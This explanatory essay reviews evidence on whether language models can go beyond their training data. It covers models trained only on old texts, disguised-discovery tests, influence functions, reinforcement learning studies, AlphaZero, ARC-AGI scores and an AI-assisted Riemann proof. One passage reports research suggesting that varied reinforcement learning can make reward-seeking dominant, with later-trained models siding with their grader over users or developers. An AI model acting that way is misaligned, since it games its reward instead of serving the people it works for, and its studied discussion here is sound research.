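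This is an old problem with claims that computers have made discoveries. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins recalls BACON, a program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion in the 1980s. People had given it data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work them out from raw observations full of errors.

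Hla's *GPT-1905* describes a sister model of the same size, trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. Its training data cover Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity, so it would suit the other version of Hassabis's test fairly well. However, a test on special relativity would distinguish less clearly between the two explanations, because Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had most of the equations by 1905.

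### Talkie, a model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. In April 2026, it was the largest model they knew of that was trained only on old texts.

Levine and colleagues first measured how surprising later history was to Talkie. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a piece with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so a one-in-eight chance gives three bits. They gave Talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and divided the total surprise by the length of the text. The surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

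This does not yet test forecasting. Talkie would assign a low probability to a sentence about television or Khrushchev because of the words, even if a shrewd observer in 1930 might have expected the event. Leakage may also have affected the timing of the rise, since Talkie turned out to contain some information about the Second World War.

Levine and colleagues suggest testing Talkie's ability to invent by seeing whether it can arrive at the ideas in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, or Chester Carlson's 1942 photocopying patent. They give no results. The helicopter would be the weakest test, because engineers had already built several that got off the ground before 1931.

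The researchers did test programming, which nobody in 1930 could have written about. They gave Talkie and smaller models of the same kind a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. This standard is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would meet it 63% of the time. The models did far worse than models trained on the web, but results improved slowly with model size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

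In the most interesting case, the model saw a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that copied the example and made small, almost random changes would also find this solution sometimes, especially with 100 attempts. Solving a harder problem, in which the decoder had to undo two operations in reverse order, would be better evidence.

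The comparison with a "modern twin" is more informative than any of these tests. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computing, so that only the data differed. Talkie did worse on standard tests, but about half of the gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. They suspect that poor scans and the different mix of subjects account for the rest. The two models did similarly well on language understanding and working with numbers. So a model can apparently learn basic skills from quite different texts, while its factual knowledge depends on which texts it was trained on.

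Training on text from 1930 or earlier requires transcribing scanned pages, and older transcription software makes many mistakes. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

Levine and colleagues also found leakage from later texts. An earlier version of Talkie could name the president in 1936 and some of the laws he had signed. The current version still has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and Zhang Jiaxin reports that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly. Libraries misdate books, and publishers add new introductions and footnotes to old ones. Even a filter that left only one part in 100,000 of GPT-1900's text modern would let through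 220,000 tokens, enough for two books. A few pages on photons would be enough to spoil the photoelectric test.

The chat version of Talkie also had help from modern AI. One of Anthropic's Claude models judged its answers during training, and another held practice conversations with it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, therefore doubts that it is entirely free of modern material. When he asked it to draw a pelican on a bicycle in a modern graphics format, it produced old-fashioned prose instead of an answer, as Hla's model had, and said that somebody had generated such a picture in 1860.

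### Too small to tell?

None of the historical models had come close to an Einstein-like breakthrough by September 2026. The most obvious explanation is that they are small. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed to train a language model at six operations per parameter per token, which gives these rough figures:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens of text | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
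| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-1905 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ |

Llama 3.1, which is now far from the best, took almost 2,000 times as much computing as Talkie and nearly 90,000 times as much as GPT-1900. GPT-1900 can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, far fewer than a typical physics paper contains. Hobbyists work on an even smaller scale. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a model with 340 million parameters and a 1900 cutoff that cost about $80.

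More money could make these models larger, but the amount of text written by 1900 is fixed. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. They planned to release one comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. Nobody would expect the original ChatGPT to discover general relativity, even though its training data covered the theory. A model trained only on text from before 1900 or 1911 would also have less to learn from than one with a 1930 cutoff.

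A failure by one of these models is therefore weak evidence that reasoning cannot go beyond the training data. Comparing the model with its modern twin, a model of the same size, could make failures more informative. If the twin could solve problems of similar difficulty that were missing from its own training data, and the historical model could not solve its problems, size would not explain the failure. At present, both models would probably fail.

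Reinforcement learning, as well as more text, might improve a historical model. Current reasoning models got much of their skill from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. A developer could train a historical model the same way on problems from nineteenth-century mathematics textbooks, without revealing any later physics. That might produce a model that knew only what people knew in 1900 but reasoned much better than GPT-1900. Such a model would test the general-ability explanation far better, because its ability would improve while its knowledge stayed fixed.

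### Discoveries in disguise

Another approach is to use a full-sized modern model but disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without their field's special terms, and ask models to solve them. However, a model trained on a wide range of texts may still recognize the discovery.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much the disguise can matter. Researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model pairs of competing explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. In one pair, Lorentz kept the aether, the medium in which light waves were supposed to travel, while Einstein did without it. The researchers ran each case 12 times with the real names, 12 times with every name replaced, and 12 times with the names replaced and without the statistics on how well each explanation fitted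 the data. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two cases the researchers constructed | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that in these five cases the model behaved as if it was recalling the answer, not judging the explanations. It still got relativity right despite the disguise because the theory's formulas contain the expression 1/√(1 − v²), which is easy to recognise whatever the symbols are called.

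The last two rows make the result harder to interpret than the totals suggest. The model presumably had no history to recall for the two constructed cases, yet its score on them fell from 83% to 25%. Either the original names revealed part of the answer, or text full of meaningless names is harder to follow, as it is for people. The overall 48% looks like guessing only because it averages relativity with the other four cases. In those four, the model got 17 of 48 right with the names replaced, fewer than coin flips would usually get, so something seems to have misled it. The 60 trials also cover only five cases, so they provide much less evidence than 60 independent tests would. The experiment gives good reason not to trust a model's success on famous discoveries, but it does not measure how well the model reasons about unfamiliar ones.

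Dong Zhang's *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) avoids the problem of recognition by changing the laws of physics. Zhang wrote everyday descriptions of events in three worlds. In the first, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, which a model has mostly seen in texts that explain why it is wrong. The third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics.

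Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the leading models in the spring of 2026. In each run, a model got ten to twelve observations and had to find the rules behind them. Then, in a new session for each task, it put its rules into a usable form, predicted the outcomes of new situations, and looked for errors in its own work. To pass a run, a model had to succeed at all of the first three stages. The models passed 6 of 15 runs in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's, and none of 15 in Decay World.

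These passes are better evidence of reasoning than a correct derivation of relativity would be, because no textbook contains the answers for the first world. The pass rates also understate what the models could do at each stage, because a model with a 74% chance of success at each of three stages would pass only about 40% of its runs.

In Decay World the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. The same could happen in the first world. If a cart is pushed from rest with a constant force for twice as long, it goes twice as far under the invented law, because its speed is steady, but four times as far under Newton's law, because it keeps accelerating. A model that reverted to Newton's law would correctly say that the cart goes further but give the wrong distance. Physics students often make the opposite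 mistake and assume that a steady push produces a steady speed, so falling back on familiar rules does not prove an inability to reason.

The models did worst at checking their own work. In every world, at least two-thirds of the runs that contained an error ended with the model reporting that there was none. This is fairly direct evidence about what Byrnes calls discernment, and it suggests that these models could not have built on their own conclusions for long without somebody to correct them. Newer models may be better at catching their own errors.

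### Can a language model jump?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that more text and computing would not be enough for Hassabis's test. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans:

- Deduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag, so they are white.
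- Induction: these beans are from the bag and they are white, so perhaps all the beans in the bag are.
- Abduction: these beans are white, and so are all the beans in the bag, so perhaps these came from it.

Abduction means guessing at an explanation. Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction because Newton's theory already fitted the observations extremely well, apart from a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any errors to reduce. Deduction couldn't supply the theory's starting assumptions either, since a deduction has to begin from assumptions.

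According to Zahavy, Einstein got them by imagining physical experience. In 1907 he realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel any weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy believes a language model can't take this step because it has only words, with no experience of falling to connect them to. He proposes a world model, a program that simulates physical surroundings and lets an AI act in them, so that it could cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens.

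According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can already choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. They might also detect that Maxwell's equations and Newton's mechanics contradict each other. He thinks a current model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity.

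A short calculation shows how much follows once someone has made the jump. Imagine a lift of height h accelerating upwards through empty space at a rate g. A flash of light from the floor takes a time h/c to reach the ceiling, where c is the speed of light. Meanwhile the ceiling gains a speed of gh/c away from the flash, so the light arrives with its frequency lowered by a fraction

gh/c²

If gravity and acceleration are locally the same, light that climbs a tower on Earth must lose the same fraction of its frequency. For a tower 22.5 metres high, that is about 2.5 parts in a million billion. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka confirmed the effect at Harvard in 1960. The calculation needs only school algebra, but nobody would think to do it without Einstein's assumption.

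Since that assumption was in print by 1911, a model could pass Hassabis's test by doing only the part that Zahavy already thinks possible. To prove him wrong, a model would have to pass with a cutoff of about 1906 and without being given the lift as a hint.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises two of several replies that question whether the jump requires experience of the physical world. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. There is therefore more than one way to reach the theory, but a physicist in 1911 could not have taken Feynman's because quantum field theory did not exist. Farmer argues that some abduction consists of recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same, which may not require a body. Einstein's assumption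 fits this description. Physicists had known since Newton that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, and textbooks treated this as a coincidence, so someone who had only read the textbooks could, in principle, have asked why the two are equal.

Balani and Panda themselves offer a counterexample in Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light in discrete amounts. He did it to make a formula work, with no appeal to bodily experience. They still think that current language models couldn't have done the same. In their view, a thinker abandons a basic rule only when errors have real physical consequences for the thinker, and errors have none for a model whose parameters stay frozen. This is the weaker half of their paper, because the errors of classical physics had no physical consequences for Planck either, and reinforcement learning does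 change a model when it gets things wrong.

They are also wrong that Planck had no data to learn from and was reacting to a prediction of infinite energy. He found his formula in October 1900 by fitting it to new measurements from Berlin, and introduced discrete amounts of energy two months later to justify it. So one of the most famous jumps in physics began with something close to induction. Physicists only started to worry seriously about the infinite energy some years afterwards.

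Einstein had more data than Zahavy suggests, too. In December 1907 he wrote to a friend that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit, and he later dropped an early version of general relativity partly because it got that orbit wrong. Zahavy may still be right that current models can't find such assumptions, but he predicts that they are "structurally incapable" of it without reporting an experiment that tests this. Huxiu instead expects a model trained on old physics to fail because it would judge new ideas by the standards of old physics, but Einstein learned those standards from the same books and still developed general relativity.

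In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue that the hard part of discovery is asking the right question. This would explain why tests like Hla's are easier than real discovery, since the examiner has already chosen the question. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or field theory. AI has produced examples of the first two, but in July 2026 they could not name a new framework produced by AI. But people have needed about four centuries to produce a handful of frameworks, so the lack of one after a few years of capable AI is not much evidence that AI can't produce them.

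## Experiments on what AI models take from their training

To find out whether a language model repeated an answer or applied a method, researchers can trace which training documents made the answer more likely, or change the training and test what the model can still do. Training a model only on old texts is a fairly crude way to do this.

### Answers and methods

To learn exactly how much one document contributed to an answer, a developer would have to remove that document from the training data, retrain the model and compare the two models. This would be too expensive to do for millions of documents. An *influence function* estimates a document's contribution without retraining.

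The idea works even for a "model" that consists of a single number, such as an average. Suppose 100 measurements average 50, and one of them is 149. The other 99 average exactly 49. An influence function gets nearly the same result without recalculating the average. The measurement is 99 above the average and has a hundredth of the weight, so removing it should lower the average by about 0.99, to 49.01.

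The estimate for a language model combines the direction in which the document pushes the model's parameters, how freely they can move that way given the rest of the training data, and how much the movement changes the probability of the answer. Researchers have to simplify the calculation heavily because the model has billions of parameters.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple maths problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of the line between two points. The researchers then ranked five million documents from the models' *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

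For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7% of the mathematical problems. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Ruis and colleagues did find steps of the solutions to 13 of 20 arithmetic problems elsewhere in the five million documents, but those documents had less influence.

The influential documents for the mathematical problems often explained or used the right method. For all 20 slope problems, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that gave a formula or computer program for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others, whereas each factual question mostly depended on its own documents.

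So the models had learned methods from their training data and could apply them to new numbers, which is a modest kind of generalisation. The five million documents were a small sample of the training data and may not have included the most important ones. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant. In a separate check, they deleted influential documents from a later stage of training and trained the model again. Its accuracy fell further than when they deleted the same number at random.

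In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The resulting models did much worse on tests of that subject than models trained on unfiltered data, but about as well on unrelated tests. They could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt. This agrees with the comparison between Talkie and its modern twin, where knowledge of facts depended on the particular training texts much more than basic skills did. Those skills could still come from data, if a model can learn them from almost any large and varied collection of text.

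### Better odds or new abilities?

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers instead of training it to imitate examples. This greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming. But the base model, meaning the model before this stage, might already solve the same problems occasionally, and reinforcement learning might only make it more reliable.

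Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model has produced n answers and c of them are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. Suppose 2 of 100 answers are correct. Pass@1 is 2%. For pass@50, imagine picking 50 of the 100 answers at random. The chance of leaving out one correct answer is 50/100, and the chance of then leaving out the other is 49/99. The chance of missing both is about 25%, so pass@50 is about 75%.

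In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models, and versions of them trained further with reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

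An invented example with 100 problems shows how this can happen:

| Model | Chance of success on each attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% on every problem | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% on 50 problems, zero on the rest | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning has made this model eight times as likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but the trained model cannot solve half of the problems at all.

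Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school problems that it rarely got right and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain much of the result. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

Training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger model raised its score however many attempts it was allowed. In the terms of the Moon debate, the model gained more from inheritance than from practice. But the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had gained much of its reasoning skill through reinforcement learning, so some of what the weaker model inherited came from practice.

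Later work has found the same pattern in other models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts. Most of the improvement came from learning to lay out answers properly, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. It concludes that such training "does not expand" what a model can do. These numbers are weak evidence for that, because the pass@64 scores match 20 and then 19 solved problems out of 30, so the fall may be due to a single problem.

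The distinction between reliability and ability also becomes less clear in long tasks. If a model gets each step right half the time, it will complete 20 steps in a row about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 95% a step, it will complete all 20 more than a third of the time. In practice, only the trained model can do the task, even though the base model could already do each step half the time.

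### Shortcuts

Researchers can more easily test whether reinforcement learning can create new abilities when they know everything a model has seen. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on a game with strings of letters. The rules let a player replace certain groups of letters with a single letter, or the reverse. If *ae* can become *c*, and *bc* can become *a*, then *bae* becomes *bc* and finally *a*. During pretraining the model saw only single steps like these.

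The researchers then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the correct letter within a fixed length of text. The ordinary step-by-step solutions to the harder problems were too long to fit, so the model could solve them only with shortcuts, such as going straight from *bae* to *a*.

At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Shortcuts became common only after thousands of rounds of training, and the model then reused many of those it had found. The researchers could check every step, so they know the shortcuts were valid combinations of the rules and not errors that happened to earn a reward.

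They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it simplify logical circuits. At the four levels that required shortcuts, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts after reinforcement learning, whereas before it had rarely solved any within 1,024. It also learned to replace "X, or else exactly one of Y and Y" with X, which is valid because "exactly one of Y and Y" can never be true. Nobody had shown the model this simplification and the training never required it, but the model applied it correctly to seven of nine test circuits.

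This is the best evidence of 2026 that reinforcement learning can produce something the base model could not do in practice. The novelty is limited, though, because the shortcuts compress steps the model already knew, and the hard problems were hard only because of the limit on length. But people also make much of their progress by compressing known steps. For example, a mathematician who has proved a theorem can then use it in one line.

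Abdulsalam and colleagues also changed the pretraining data. The model learned to use shortcuts reliably only if it had often seen several simplifications in a row. The same number of simplifications scattered among other moves helped much less. The reward led the model to combine things it had already learned, but whether it had learned suitable things to combine depended on the pretraining data.

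Reinforcement learning also needs some early successes. In the common method, a model attempts the same problem several times and the training favours whatever the better attempts have in common. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to favour. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has less than a 1% chance of solving it in eight attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore proposes a curriculum, like the graded exercises in a textbook. Training in the letter game was similar in that 60% of the problems were easy enough to solve without shortcuts.

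Results from other controlled studies are mixed. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, this strengthened good moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes strengthened good moves that had almost never appeared before, but it also reinforced bad ones. For the larger models, reinforcement learning hardly changed pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, and spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised it more.

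*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a test with two kinds of algebra problem, one best solved by working forwards and the other by working backwards. Models that had been shown only one method improved only on the problems that method suited. A model that had been shown both learned to choose the right one for each problem, but didn't develop a third. This fits the view that the range of methods a model can use comes from its data.

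Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model a search tool and questions that require finding one fact to look up another, such as the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, gaining five questions and losing one. This is weak evidence that training widened the range of questions the model could solve, because if gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of the six changes would be gains about 11% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the model gained three and lost three.

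The other comparison is more convincing, and it shows that training by reward worked better on this task than imitating expert solutions. A third version of the model, trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training questions, solved only 73. The version trained by reward solved nine questions that the third version couldn't, and missed only one that the third version solved.

Most of these experiments are tiny by current standards. Zhai and colleagues trained on 200 questions, with about 16,000 attempts in all. Lambert (2026) estimates in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that leading developers now train models in about a million different task environments and generally use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The company Reflection used more than 100 million attempts to train its model Beam, over 6,000 times as many as Zhai and colleagues.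 Small experiments can show that reinforcement learning sometimes only improves a model's odds of success, but they can't establish a limit for runs as large as Beam's.

### Learning from no human examples

The most successful case of learning without human examples is still in board games. AlphaGo learned to imitate human players before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started with random moves.

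AlphaGo Zero's neural network gives a probability to each possible move in a position and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program tries out 1,600 lines of play, concentrating on those that seem promising. This search usually selects better moves than the network would alone. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the search spends 400 of its trials on the first, 1,120 on the second and 80 on the third. The network then learns to give them 25%, 70% and 5%. After the game, it also learns to bring its estimates of who would win from each position closer to the actual result. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

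After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee. It rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves and found some new ones, but it learned in a different order from people. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, a simple way of capturing stones that can run across the whole board, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

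Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the games of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but was worse at winning, since it had learned human mistakes as well as human skill.

In 2018 the same group published results for AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In chess it overtook Stockfish, one of the best programs of the time, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. AlphaZero later played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest.

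AlphaZero is a clear success for general learning ability over inherited knowledge, but it depends on the games' exact rules, which let a program look ahead without a real board and tell for certain who has won. It also depends on playing many games quickly. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in training, which would take about 5,000 years at an hour each. A later program, MuZero, looked ahead using learned predictions instead of the rules, but it still practised in an exact simulation.

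Self-play also works from the first game. Two players who move at random will still finish a game of Go, and one will win. A language model that starts from nothing would have to produce a correct answer by chance. Choosing at random among 50,000 pieces of text, it would produce a particular two-piece answer only about once in 2.5 billion attempts. Shen and colleagues therefore consider learning from experience alone impractical for language models at present, so developers begin with human text.

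In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) had a model write additional training material based on a fixed collection of human documents, without help from a stronger model. Yang reports that pretraining on this material improved the model's basic abilities. The method adds no new measurements, so the gain must come from using the original documents more fully.

AlphaZero is also evidence that broad data matters. Its learning method worked for three games, but each game needed a separately trained network, and the chess network could not play Go. This fairly general method produced narrow players from narrow data, while language models, which have broader abilities, were trained on a broad collection of text.

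### Does variety favour general strategies?

Broad training data might give a model many separate skills, or it might favour skills that work everywhere. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a program that was rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Running right would have stopped working if the coin had been in a different place each time.

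*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, even if the total computing stays the same.

This could happen because variety gives a strategy that works everywhere an advantage over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a model practices for 10,000 rounds, split evenly among its environments. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn a reward in 1,000 rounds. With 1,000 environments, it can earn one in only ten. A strategy that works everywhere can earn a reward in all 10,000 rounds in both cases.

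This is the most direct theoretical support for the formula of an ordinary learning algorithm plus general data. But a general strategy may not be the one developers wanted. Working out what the grader will reward and doing that, for example, works in every environment. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post with a toy model, suggests that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

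Experiments have given mixed results on whether reinforcement learning makes models favor what their grader wants. Højmark and colleagues taught versions of one OpenAI model that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another, and found that versions from later in reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce this with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such shift. That was a small course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

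### Unfamiliar tools and games

In 2023 the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik asked children, adults and language models how to solve everyday problems without the usual tool. In one problem, they had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round base, or a stove. The ruler is associated with compasses, but only the teapot would help. Children between three and seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time, and GPT-4 about 76%. Several other models did much worse, although they were fairly good at saying which objects belonged together. Yiu and colleagues concluded that language models were better at passing on existing knowledge than at innovating.

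GPT-4's score was already close to the children's, and it is now a very old model, so the test can't show what today's language models are unable to do. The test was also easier than inventing a tool, because it offered the useful object as one of a few choices, while an inventor has to think of it. And the problems have been public since 2023, so a newer model could score well partly because the paper was in its training data.

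The ARC-AGI tests are a more determined attempt to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. They grew out of François Chollet's proposal to define intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2. The third version consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games avoid language and outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

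The foundation that runs the tests, ARC Prize, lists these results for 2026:

| Model | Month | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Beam 1.0 | October | 74.0% | 23.5% | not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
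| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The best models therefore score close to the maximum on all three tests. However, GPT-5.6 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small did well on the grid puzzles but very badly on the games. This fits Quintin Pope's expectation that a model's abilities will stay close to its training data. Beam's results also suggest that a very large amount of reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make a model good at unfamiliar puzzles.

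GPT-6's score depended heavily on its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of connecting the model to the games. Its best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it reached 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. Better software around the model may therefore explain part of the jump from GPT-5.6, though even 62.7% is far above GPT-5.6's 7.8%.

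The model also learned the games quickly, needing fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels when its reasoning was preserved. It developed its own shorthand for the objects and rules in each game and used it to plan several moves ahead. This is strong evidence against the idea that language models need enormous amounts of practice for every new task, as AlphaZero did for chess.

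It is less clear how unfamiliar the games were. The foundation keeps the test games hidden but has published others like them, and a developer can make thousands of similar games for training. If OpenAI did so, the hidden games were closer to new examples of a familiar task than to a new kind of task. If GPT-6 instead learned mostly from text and computer programs, its success at games without words would be excellent evidence that broad data can produce broad ability. We can't tell from the scores which happened, but a developer could test the effect of such games by training the same model with and without them.

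ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. In its games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite solution. Neither an engineer with a failing rocket engine nor someone looking for a new theory of gravity has these advantages.

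## AI solutions to open problems

Unsolved problems in mathematics also have definite answers, but no textbook contains them. AI systems solved hundreds of these problems in 2026, after training on much of what mathematicians had written. How far a solution went beyond that training depends on what text the model had processed, what information people gave it, what checked its work and which ideas were new.

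### The Riemann hypothesis

Near a large number x, roughly one number in every ln x is prime. Adding up these densities gives an estimate of how many primes there are below any limit. Below one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected such errors with the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which he extended to complex numbers for which the sum has no finite value. Each point where the extended function equals zero adds a wave to the count of primes, and the wave grows like x^a, where a is the real part of that point. Riemann conjectured that a is always ½, apart from some harmless exceptions. If x is 10²⁰, x^0.5 is ten billion and x^0.6 is a trillion, so a single stray zero could make the errors far larger.

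The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across a = ½, so a proof only has to exclude zeros on one side. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes how the November 2026 proof does this. The proof's one hard part is an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes, which holds on stretches arbitrarily far along the number line. A zero with a real part above ½ would produce a wave whose crests exceeded that limit. Mathematicians already knew how to derive the hypothesis from such a limit, but nobody had been able to prove the limit.

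### Alpöge's part and Claude's

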